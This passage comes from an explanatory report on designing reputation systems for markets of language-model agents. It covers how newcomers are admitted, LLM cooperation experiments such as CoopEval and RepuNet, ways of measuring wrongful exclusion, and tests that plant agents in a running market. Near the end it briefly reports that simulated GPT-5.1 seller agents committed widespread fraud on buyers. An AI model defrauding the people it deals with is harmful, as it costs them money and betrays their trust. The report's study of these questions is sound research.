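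A designer can limit the harm by letting a newcomer's own results quickly outweigh those of its group. For a newcomer from a group whose members cooperate half the time, three successes raise its score from 0.5 to 0.8 if the group's history counts as two reports, but to only 0.57 if it counts as 20. The designer should also reserve part of the exploration share for groups with few or poor results, because clients are unlikely to test them voluntarily.

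### Which remedy suits which threat

| Main threat | Suitable remedy | What the operator must watch |
|---|---|---|
| Clients prefer proven partners, though few newcomers cheat | An exploration share, or first jobs that the operator pays for | Clients that give careless or false reports on newcomers |
| Cheats return under new names | Small first jobs, an entry fee or a deposit | Honest agents that want only a few deals |
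| One owner floods the market with names | Trials rationed by verified owner, or sponsors liable for each newcomer | Borrowed identities and sponsors that vouch for themselves |
| Cheating comes in waves | Trust that adapts to recent strangers | Rivals that send in cheats to discredit newcomers |
| Patient defectors wait for a large job | A deposit that grows with the size of the job | Newcomers without capital |
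| Many newcomers cannot do the work | Automatic tests, then one small job with a detailed public report | Tests that developers can train their agents to pass |

An operator that issues one permanent name per owner can drop the charges aimed at returning cheats and spend the money on first jobs.

Adaptive trust works best with a small exploration share, a fraction of interactions reserved for newcomers. If clients learn about strangers only by dealing with them, a wave of cheating can reduce their trust so far that they stop dealing with strangers, and they will not notice when honest newcomers return. Reserving even 1 per cent of interactions would give a market with 1,000 interactions a day ten new observations daily.

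## Allowing for how language-model agents use reputations

The methods for admitting newcomers assume that clients trust agents with good records most, agents with no record less, and agents with bad records least. Agents that learn by trial and error can learn to do this if it benefits them. An agent built on a language model already has habits from its training, and it reads a record as text alongside its instructions. It may misread a good record or give it less weight than these methods assume.

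### Comparing reputation with other arrangements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with three other arrangements for sustaining cooperation. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning on and one with it off. They were told to maximise their own points.

The agents played four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. In the public goods game, three players can each put a point into a pot that grows by half before they share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand another 4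 dollars to a business that quadruples the money, and the business owner decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

Under repetition, the same players met every round and saw the results of their last three rounds. Under reputation, they got random new partners each round and saw each partner's last three rounds. A richer version of reputation also showed how each partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how those agents' own partners had behaved. The prompts stated an 80 per cent chance of another round. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published plan. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's choice. The models proposed and voted on the plans and contracts.

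The scores below put the payoff from universal defection at 0 and the payoff from universal cooperation at 100.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
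| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the score is also the percentage of cooperative choices, because each such choice adds the same amount to the players' total. Early rounds count for more. In the trust game, the score is the percentage of investors that handed over the extra money. Whether the owner shared the returns does not affect the total, so the score can be high even when owners often cheat by keeping them.

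Records raised cooperation but did not always protect the agents that cooperated. In the public goods game with the richer records, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned 0.95 points per round, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.15. A player that keeps its point always earns at least 1, so Gemini must sometimes have contributed when the others did not. The reputation system failed here to make defectors earn less than cooperators, as it is supposed to do.

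Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to the models that earned more, and the average scores for repetition, mediation and contracts rose to 99 or 100. They had no sensible way to run this simulation for reputation, so the encouraging result does not cover it.

### Why records helped less than familiar partners

In theory, all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, but some are harder to use. An agent that keeps the same partner only has to consider how that partner has treated it. An agent with a new partner has to predict the partner's behaviour from its past choices, and consider how its own choice will look to agents it has not met. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' reasoning. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than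 under any other arrangement. Arguments from reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation.

Tewolde suggests that the agents also lacked a shared norm for interpreting the histories. An agent couldn't tell from a partner's record alone whether a defection was cheating or a response to cheating, which is the weakness of image scoring. It also couldn't refuse a partner. Its only protection against a likely defector was to defect as well, which added a defection to its own record.

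These marks then affected how later partners treated the agents. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against agents that had defected in the previous round. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except Gemini also defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the first round, before any agent had a record. Many agents therefore began the second round with a bad mark.

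### More history did not help

The standing rule should solve part of this problem, and the proof in *CoopEval* that reputation can sustain cooperation relies on it. To apply the rule, an agent must know whom its partner defected against. But the average score fell from 32 to 23 when the models received this information.

Tewolde suggests that the additional information cluttered the prompt, which listed a partner's recent games, then the earlier games of the agents that partner had met, and so on. The model had to work out from this nested list who deserved cooperation.

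It is safer to conclude that the extra history did not help than that it did harm, since the evidence of harm is weaker than the averages suggest. Nearly two thirds of the difference comes from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the history and the chance of another round. Over the five combinations they tried, the models cooperated about 44 per cent of the time with either kind of record. An operator could instead calculate each agent's standing and show clients only the result, but the experiment did not test such a system.

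Another result seems to contradict the theory, under which a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with only the partner's record visible, the cooperation score fell from 54 to 41 to 32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent. The scoring method may partly explain this, since it gives early rounds more weight when the chance of continuing is lower. The first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score at 70 per cent and half at 80 per cent. If cooperation declined as bad marks accumulated, a lower chance of continuing would raise the score even if the models behaved identically.

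### When no record is better than a good one

With a reputation system in place, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. A designer would expect the opposite, and even mild distrust of good records can badly damage cooperation.

Suppose agents cooperate with 70 per cent of partners whose last act was cooperative and with 10 per cent of partners whose last act was a defection. If x is the share of cooperative acts, it settles where

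x = 0.7x + 0.1(1 − x), which gives x = 1/4.

If agents cooperated with 90 per cent of the partners whose last act was cooperative, only half of all acts would be cooperative. Each refusal to cooperate with a cooperator leads to further refusals, as it does under image scoring.

A preference for strangers would also remove the incentive to keep a name, even for honest agents. Suppose the same agents cooperate with 80 per cent of strangers. In the task market, an honest agent would then earn 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 per dealing under its own name, and 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 if it took a new name every time. A defector that did the same would earn 2.4.

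However, the experiment doesn't show that newcomers have an advantage in general. All the agents started together, so they lacked histories only in the first round, and no model ever had to choose between a newcomer and an established agent. The models may have become more cautious after others had cheated them, regardless of their current partner's record. Strangers also met plenty of defection in two of the four games.

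Newcomers may not always fare worst. An operator who gives them extra help without checking how clients treat them may therefore favour agents that already do better than established cooperators.

### Agreements that work without a record

Contracts and mediation had the highest average scores, and neither requires a history, so they could help newcomers from their first deal. Suppose two players in *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma agree that whoever defects pays the other 2. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. If the partner defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is better in both cases, so a player doesn't need to predict what its partner will do.

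A mediator can achieve much the same by cooperating when both players delegate to it and defecting on behalf of a player that delegates alone. In most games, the models unanimously approved at least one proposal for such terms 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which lowered the average.

This would be harder in a market. The program that ran the games detected every defection, but in a market somebody has to judge the work before a payment is due, as with a forfeited stake, and a newcomer needs enough money to cover the payment. Contracts can also hurt an agent that agrees to bad terms. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs.

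### A system in which reputation worked

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) got far better results with a system called RepuNet, described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation, scores it from −1 to 1 and decides whether to keep dealing with the partner. It also updates its view of its own reputation. It can then gossip about the partner to another agent, which rates the gossip's credibility and may cut its own link to the partner.

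Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini took part in three scenarios. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, residents decided whether to join a programme that reduced the community's energy use but caused them some inconvenience. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the returns on an investment and could break the agreement after the investor had paid. The table gives the percentage of cooperation, participation or successful investment in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

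| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ten of the agents were told to be altruistic and ten to look after their own interests. The altruists alone cannot account for the results. If all agents played equally often, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time for average cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to reach 93 per cent. Without RepuNet, even the altruists must have cooperated less than a fifth of the time.

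Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points. In a group of 20, agents soon interact directly with many of the others, so gossip might be more useful in a larger market.

Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut their links to agents with bad ones. Reputations correlated strongly with behaviour, so most of the isolated agents were probably defectors. But Ren and colleagues did not test whether any of the isolated agents would have cooperated if others had kept dealing with them. The rules also made links easier to lose than to gain. An agent could cut a link because of gossip but could form one only after dealing with the other agent directly, so praise could improve a stranger's reputation without giving it a new partner.

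In the energy scenario, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, and the most discussed agents had the best reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. The prompt may have encouraged the friendly tone, since it described sharing a different view with a friend as "effective and constructive".

Newcomers may be at a disadvantage if clients are used to hearing praise for established agents, because those clients may take silence about a newcomer as a bad sign.

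### Which differences in design matter

| Feature | *CoopEval*'s reputation games | RepuNet |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Every agent maximises its own points | Half the agents are self-interested and half altruistic |
| Partners | Random in every round | Agents can keep or drop partners |
| Information | A log of the last three rounds | The agents' own written judgements, and gossip |
| Guidance on judging others | None | Prompts name trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence |
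| Models in a group | Several | One |
| Rounds measured | All, with more weight on early ones | The last five |

The payoffs probably don't explain the contrast. In both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cheats a cooperator gains exactly as much as it would lose if one later round ended in mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation. That amount is 1 point in *CoopEval* and 2 in RepuNet.

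The written judgements probably explain part of it. When agents could still gossip but no longer formed reputations, cooperation in the three scenarios fell to between 26 and 46 per cent. A written judgement reduces a partner's history to a few sentences and a score, so the agent does not have to reinterpret a log at every meeting. The prompts also gave all the agents the same idea of what to look for.

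Partner choice may matter just as much. A RepuNet agent could respond to a defector by leaving, whereas an agent in the other experiment could respond only by defecting, which damaged its own record. Ren and colleagues did not run the system without partner choice or without altruists, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that RepuNet started with altruistic agents. In their system, ALIGN, every agent has a selfish goal. Its main test is a repeated donation game in which no two agents meet more than once, so agents can't reciprocate directly. After each encounter, the recipient publishes a comment about the donor, choosing one of five tones that express different degrees of approval or criticism.

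Zhu and colleagues prove that such comments can sustain cooperation if the game has no known end and agents weight future payoffs by at least c/b. As in other reputation systems, universal defection is also stable. If agents know which round is last, cooperation fails even when everyone can see everything.

Zhu and colleagues report that gossip consistently increased cooperation in experiments with eight models. Agents gradually stopped cooperating with persistent defectors, including ones that had entered to exploit the group. Labels that marked an agent only as good or bad could not fully replace gossip, which also conveyed to other agents what conduct the community expected.

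ALIGN's donation game had neither altruists nor lasting partners, so reputation can sustain cooperation without either. This makes the lack of a shared norm a more likely reason for the low scores in *CoopEval*. In both systems where reputation worked well, agents exchanged or stored judgements in words. But ALIGN's prompts could also include an explanation of the game's equilibrium, and a market operator cannot be sure that outside agents will have such an explanation.

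Public comments leave newcomers vulnerable to false reports. Only the recipient reports on the donor, so after one deal a newcomer's whole reputation depends on one partner's honesty. Zhu and colleagues report that agents could filter out false comments by comparing them with their own experience, but an agent that has never dealt with the newcomer can't make this comparison.

### From games to markets

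All of these results come from games or simulated trade. The models knew the payoffs, and in *CoopEval* the records were always accurate. None of the three studies shows how an agent that shops or hires on a real site would weigh a rating against price, search ranking or the first offer it receives.

These habits could affect a newcomer more than its score does. If a site sorts agents by rating and the client's model favours those at the top of the list, the rating affects the choice both directly and through list position. Moving a newcomer up the list might then help it more than raising its starting score. If the model accepts the first adequate offer, a newcomer that replies quickly could find work without any record.

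The results may not carry over to other models either. With no arrangement to support cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of *CoopEval*'s four games, unlike the newer models. RepuNet's main results come from GPT-4o mini, although Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached 95 per cent cooperation in its Prisoner's Dilemma.

Even the same model can behave differently in another setting. Without reputations or gossip, GPT-4o mini cooperated 9 per cent of the time in RepuNet's Prisoner's Dilemma and 36 per cent of the time in ALIGN's donation game, even though half the agents in RepuNet, and none in ALIGN, had altruistic instructions. The description of the game, its payoffs and the number of rounds may all have influenced the model more than its assigned character did.

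Zhu and colleagues found that models built for reasoning cooperated when a good reputation made it worthwhile but not when cooperating brought no later benefit, whereas chat models sometimes cooperated against their own interests. A market that depends on its clients' goodwill may therefore stop working when the clients' owners switch to a more capable model, even if the market's rules and records stay the same.

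## Testing a design for wrongly excluded cooperators

The same rules can work with one model's agents and fail with another's, so an operator should test a design before the market opens and again whenever many clients change models. Most of the experiments so far judged their systems by the cooperation rate, the share of actions that were cooperative. An agent that nobody deals with takes no actions, so it doesn't affect this rate.

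Suppose a task market has 100 agents, all willing to cooperate. Eighty of them have ten dealings each in a month and cooperate every time. The other 20 ask for work and never get any. The cooperation rate is 100 per cent, although a fifth of the cooperators have no access to the market. The average payoff per dealing is also perfect, at 2. The problem appears only in the average payoff over all 100 agents, which is 16 for the month instead of 20.

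Exclusion can even raise the cooperation rate. If the 20 excluded agents also had ten dealings each and failed in 5 per cent of them by accident, they would add 190 good actions and 10 bad ones, and the rate would fall to 99 per cent. An operator who chose the rules with the highest cooperation rate would therefore keep these agents out.

### Measures that count the missing agents

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
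|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal rate | Refusals of known cooperators ÷ their requests for a deal | Agents that have given up asking |
| Share without work | Known cooperators with no interactions ÷ all known cooperators that looked for one | Agents that get one job and no more |
| Time to first partner | Median days from first request to first deal | Jobs far below the agent's ability |
| Time to an established record | Median days to, say, the tenth report | Records that clients ignore |
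| Concentration | Gini coefficient of interactions per agent, and the share of the top three | Who the neglected agents are |
| Losses to defectors | Total losses of cheated cooperators ÷ all interactions | Cheating that nobody detects |
| Recovery after a false mark | Median days until the agent gets as much work as before | Agents that leave the market |

A known cooperator is an agent whose behaviour the tester controls. The tester can't get the first two measures from ordinary market data, because nobody can observe what an agent would have done if a client had hired it.

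The operator needs both of them, because the same refusal rate does far more harm when all the refusals fall on a few agents.

Waiting times have to include agents that are still waiting, because leaving them out repeats the mistake in the cooperation rate. Suppose six out of ten newcomers find a partner after one, two, three, four, five and six days, and the other four have none after 30. The average wait is 3.5 days for the six who found a partner, while the median for all ten is 5.5 days. The operator should also report that 40 per cent still had no partner after 30 days.

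For the same reason, Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, keeps items with a count of zero in the Gini coefficient. If agent i has cᵢ interactions, and n agents have C interactions in total, the coefficient is

G = Σ|cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2nC),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of agents. It is 0 when all agents have equal amounts of work and close to 1 when one agent has everything. In the market of 100 it is 0.2, but it would be 0 if the operator left out the 20 agents without work. The top three agents have only 3.75 per cent of the interactions, so their share is a good way to detect dominance and a poor way to detect exclusion.

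Losses to defectors belong in the same report, because a market that accepts everybody has no wrongful exclusion at all.

### Simulating the market before it opens

In a simulation, the designer knows every agent's intentions, including those of agents that never get work. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides a useful starting point. In its simulation, 50 language-model agents each had to ship one load a day for 30 days and ranked their preferred carriers from a list of 20. Carriers had limited capacity, raised their prices when demand exceeded it, and received ratings only for loads they carried.

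On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79 per cent of first choices on average. Their share later settled at about 42 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under random choice. Carriers without ratings got work because the popular ones were full. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a displayed score of 0.25, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads and ended the month with a displayed score of 0.84.

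An agent market may be less forgiving. Reliability in this simulation affected only the reviews, so a shipper lost nothing by trying an unreliable carrier. Trucks also fill up, whereas the owner of a popular software agent can often run more copies. A test for an agent market should include defectors that cause real losses and popular agents that can expand. It should also include conditions that are hard on newcomers:

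| Condition | Example setting | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Steady arrivals | Ten newcomers a day, eight of them cooperators | A growing queue of agents without a first job |
| Observation errors | 5% of reports wrong, first independently and then with all observers making the same error | Cooperators with lasting bad records |
| Whitewashing | Defectors return under a new name when their score falls below a newcomer's | Honest newcomers that clients refuse because of returning cheats |
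| Changes in demand | 10% fewer jobs for a month | Newcomers that lose all their work |

Changes in demand are easy to overlook, and a simulation with constant demand would not show how they affect newcomers. Suppose clients offer 1,000 jobs a day and prefer proven agents, which can do 900 of them. Newcomers get the other 100. If demand falls by 10 per cent, newcomers get nothing, and those that arrive during the slump build no records.

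The simulated clients should run on the models that real clients use. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes simulated markets in which language-model agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. Depending on the model and the market, the agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. A newcomer that is slow to make offers could therefore fail in such a market even with an excellent starting score. The agents didn't learn from earlier rounds, so the experiment didn't test whether experience would make them more willing to wait for later offers.

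The operator can then vary how strict the market is. One series of runs could try minimum scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 while the exploration share stays at 5 per cent. Another could hold the minimum at 0.4 and try exploration shares of 0, 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Changing both at once would make it hard to tell which caused the result. A few combined settings are worth testing afterwards, because a strict minimum may do much less harm to newcomers when some jobs are reserved for them.

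An operator should test every setting with the same simulated agents, jobs and errors. When Ezaki and colleagues compared different kinds of ratings, the set of carriers and loads that the program had drawn accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in final concentration. An operator who used a new draw for each setting could easily blame a rule for the results of a bad draw. Ezaki and colleagues also warn that five runs per setting are too few to distinguish a modest effect from none.

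In their comparison, showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the top three carriers' share from 46 to 29 per cent and doubled the shippers' average gain. Shuffling the list or mixing models from three companies had no clear effect.

### Planting cooperators in the running system

A simulation contains only the behaviour its designer thought to include, so once the market is open, the operator can register test agents that always cooperate and see how clients treat them. The test agents should look like ordinary newcomers, apply for jobs they can do and do the work properly. The operator has to decide beforehand what counts as exclusion, such as no job after 30 days and 20 applications.

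How many agents does the test need? If the true exclusion rate is u, the probability that none of n independent agents is excluded is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of u at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 60 agents and no exclusions, u is 4.9 per cent. When a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, medical researchers approximate the same figure as 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this approximation for samples of more than 30.

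| Planted agents | Agents excluded | 95% upper bound on the exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the approximation also works for subgroups. If the 60 agents include 20 from each of three developers, the bound for each developer is 14 per cent, and an operator who wants 5 per cent for each needs 180 agents. Greater confidence also takes more agents. By the exact formula, an operator who wants to be 99 per cent confident that the rate of wrongful exclusion is at most 5 per cent needs 90 agents with no exclusions.

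The calculation fails if the agents are not independent. Sixty copies with the same model and description may all succeed or fail for the same reason. If they form six batches of ten, and all the agents in a batch always get the same result, the test has only six independent results and the upper bound is 39 per cent. *Anduin* adds that a payment-based reputation system mixes up the histories of agents that share a wallet. Each planted agent therefore needs its own wallet, and if each owner is allowed only one name, the operator has to make an exception for the test.

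Planted agents also take trials away from real newcomers. If each of the 60 needs ten trials and the market can run 50 a day, they will take every trial for 12 days. If the operator instead introduces one agent a day and withdraws most of them after their first job, they will take little more than 2 per cent of the trials. The operator can let a few continue to measure how long it takes to establish a record.

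A planted newcomer should also offer a common skill for which clients already have proven partners. *Holos* reports a test in which the system took about three steps to find a single agent with a unique skill among as many as a million others. That test doesn't show whether clients would wrongly exclude a newcomer, because they have no reason to pass over the only agent that can do a job.

Planting matched pairs of agents helps to find the cause of an exclusion. The two agents could differ only in the length of their records, the size of their stakes or how quickly they reply. *Magentic Marketplace* used this method with three businesses that were identical except for their position on a list. The strongest models chose each business about equally often, so list position had little effect on their choices.

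To measure recovery, the operator can add a false complaint to the records of some established planted agents and count the days until their work returns to its earlier level. The operator should then delete the complaint and correct any marks that other agents received because of it. Planting defectors would harm real clients, so the operator should use the simulation to test how well the market catches them.

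### How an early advantage compounds

Equally good agents can end up with very different amounts of work, because each job makes the next one more likely. Take two agents, A and B, that always cooperate. Both start with a beta score of 0.5, and the first client picks A by tossing a coin. After that job, A's score rises to 0.67. If every later client picks the agent with the higher score, A will have a score of 0.92 after ten jobs, while B will still have 0.5 and no work, even though the cooperation rate is 100 per cent throughout.

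If clients choose in proportion to the scores instead, B always has at least a one in three chance of the next job, since A's score can't exceed 1. B will probably get a job soon and begin to catch up. Choosing in proportion to the number of completed jobs is much less fair. If each agent's chance is proportional to its completed jobs plus one, then in about one market in five, one agent will end up with more than 90 per cent of the work.

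Frey and van de Rijt (2016), in *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems*, tested whether people create such inequality. Their 336 participants played in groups of four buyers and four sellers. When a buyer trusted an honest seller, each earned 50 points, compared with 30 each if there was no deal. A seller who cheated earned 80 or 100, and the buyer got nothing. After seeing an honest deal, buyers chose the same seller 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. After five or more honest deals in a row, they always chose the same seller.

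When sellers had nothing to gain by cheating, buyers chose the same seller only 17 per cent of the time, so the concentration came from fear of being cheated. Sharing more information also led to more honest deals. Hiding all records to make the market more equal would therefore also reduce cooperation.

Language models may follow the crowd even without this fear. In Chupilkin's experiment, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol chose which of 114 economics papers to read, and a bad choice did them no harm. Some papers, picked at random, started with five recorded selections. Agents chose these papers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent when the same papers started at zero. The advantage was no smaller for the last five agents in each group of ten than for the first five. Choosing a paper is different from hiring an agent, and these agents could select as many papers as they liked.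 Still, the result is a good reason to test how clients respond to a visible count of past jobs.

*A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (Kolonin, Duong and colleagues, 2022) simulated 1,000 agents trading ten kinds of goods for six months. When buyers chose suppliers in proportion to their reputation scores instead of picking the highest-scoring one, average satisfaction rose from 0.76 to 0.89, and inequality adjusted for quality fell from 0.43 to 0.26.

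The paper describes the adjustment as dividing each agent's trade by the quality of its goods, but its formula divides by the agent's reputation. If a good agent has little trade because of an undeserved bad reputation, this formula makes its treatment look fair. A tester should divide by the true quality, which is available in a simulation.

### When agents start with different resources

Partner choice can also increase inequality among agents that start out unequal. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 336 people in 42 groups of eight. In each of 24 rounds, participants played in pairs and decided how much of their allowance to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by the contributor's productivity and split the result equally between the two.

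Participants received either 75 or 25 units per round and had a productivity of either 1.7 or 1.3. Each group contained two people of each of the four resulting types. In half the groups, the experimenters assigned partners so that everyone met each type equally often. In the other half, participants ranked the types every round, and a program used the rankings to match them.

The best-placed participants had both the high allowance and the high productivity. Those who contributed their whole allowance gave their partner 63.75 units, while worst-placed participants who did the same gave 16.25. A best-placed partner who contributed 26 per cent of their allowance was therefore worth as much as a worst-placed one who cooperated fully.

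About 65 per cent of all first choices went to the best-placed type, and its members played with each other in 73 per cent of rounds. The worst-placed participants played with their own type in 67 per cent of rounds, although they had asked to in only 17 per cent. The table shows how earnings differed:

| | Share of the best-placed quarter | Share of the worst-placed quarter | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
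| Starting resources | 38% | 12% | 0.25 |
| Earnings with assigned partners | 33.6% | 20.2% | 0.24 |
| Earnings with partner choice | 51.8% | 9.0% | 0.44 |

Stallen and colleagues found that cooperation fell over time with assigned partners but remained stable with partner choice. A tester who looked only at cooperation would therefore have preferred partner choice, but the study found no clear difference in total earnings.

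The problem may be less severe in markets that keep records of behaviour than it was in the experiment. Participants could see a potential partner's type but not their past behaviour, so the worst-placed could not attract partners by cooperating reliably. But the experiment also gave everyone the same allowance in every round, whatever they had earned before. In an agent market, owners can spend their earnings on better models and larger stakes, which could widen the gap further.

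An operator could limit partner choice to reduce inequality, but should not set the limits if it also runs agents in the market. *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice*, an experiment with 500 participants, reports that people with the power to set such limits used it in their own interest.

### Telling conduct from luck and resources

If defectors earn less because clients avoid them, unequal outcomes are a sign that the system works. In *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, Tsvetkova (2021) therefore measures both how widely payoffs vary and how strongly they correlate with each player's rate of cooperation.

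Tsvetkova's analysis of nine earlier experiments is more encouraging than the study of buyers and sellers. With random partners, information about past conduct reduced the spread of payoffs in seven out of eight comparisons. When players could choose partners, it increased the spread in only ten out of 23. But most players had similar numbers of partners, and when they chose partners, both sides had the same role. Tsvetkova cautions that markets of buyers and sellers may produce more lasting inequality. An agent market in which one provider can serve thousands of clients is more like those markets than like the experiments.

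The correlation also leaves out the agents that matter most here, those that never get a partner and so have no rate of cooperation. In the market with 20 idle cooperators, it can't be calculated at all, because all the active agents cooperate equally. A tester should use the agents' known intentions instead.

Popular agents may not be honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examined markets in which sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need. With GPT-5.1 agents, single sellers attracted the vast majority of customers, and fraud was widespread because buyers seemed to judge sellers mostly by price.

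A designer can test for the effect of arrival order by repeating a simulation with the same agents arriving in a different order. If the same agents come out on top, ability or conduct is the likely reason, but if other agents replace them, the original leaders owed their position to an early start. Frey and van de Rijt used a similar check with real people. Two pairs of buyers dealt with the same sellers, but neither pair could see the other's records. Many sellers who were often chosen by one pair never got a deal from the other. An operator could briefly divide new clients into two random groups with separate records, although each group would have less information about defectors.

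Designers can use matched planted agents to test the effect of resources. If an agent with a better model gets more work because its results are better, clients have good reason to prefer it. If an agent wins only because it replies a second sooner, most clients gain nothing from its advantage. Preferring agents with a large stake is partly justified, since the stake protects clients but also keeps out honest agents without capital.

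### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Design choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The cooperation rate is high, but planted newcomers find no work | Clients avoid agents without records | Exploration share and first jobs |
| Most refused cooperators have only one or two bad reports | The minimum score is too strict for short records | Threshold, and a second check before exclusion |
| Agents do not recover from false marks | Old reports never fade, or appeals don't correct the record | Expiry, probation and appeals |
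| A few agents get most of the first choices | Clients pick the top score or the first reply | Choice in proportion to scores, display of spare capacity, or a short wait before clients see offers |
| The leaders change with the order of arrival | Clients reward the number of past jobs | How the market displays long records |
| One group of agents waits much longer than others | The assessment rule or a group's history counts against its members | Assessment rule, and the weight of group histories |
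| Honest agents leave before their first job | Stakes, fees or dues are too high | Smaller first jobs or sponsors |
| Newcomers lose all their work when demand falls | They get only what proven agents can't do | A reserved share that stays in place during slumps |
| Losses rise when the exploration share rises | Cheats return under new names | Identity rules, before any cut in the share |

Real agents may also lack work because they charge too much or perform poorly. An operator who sees a long queue should compare its waiting times with those of planted agents that have the same skills and prices. If the planted agents find partners quickly, changing the admission rules will probably not help the real ones.
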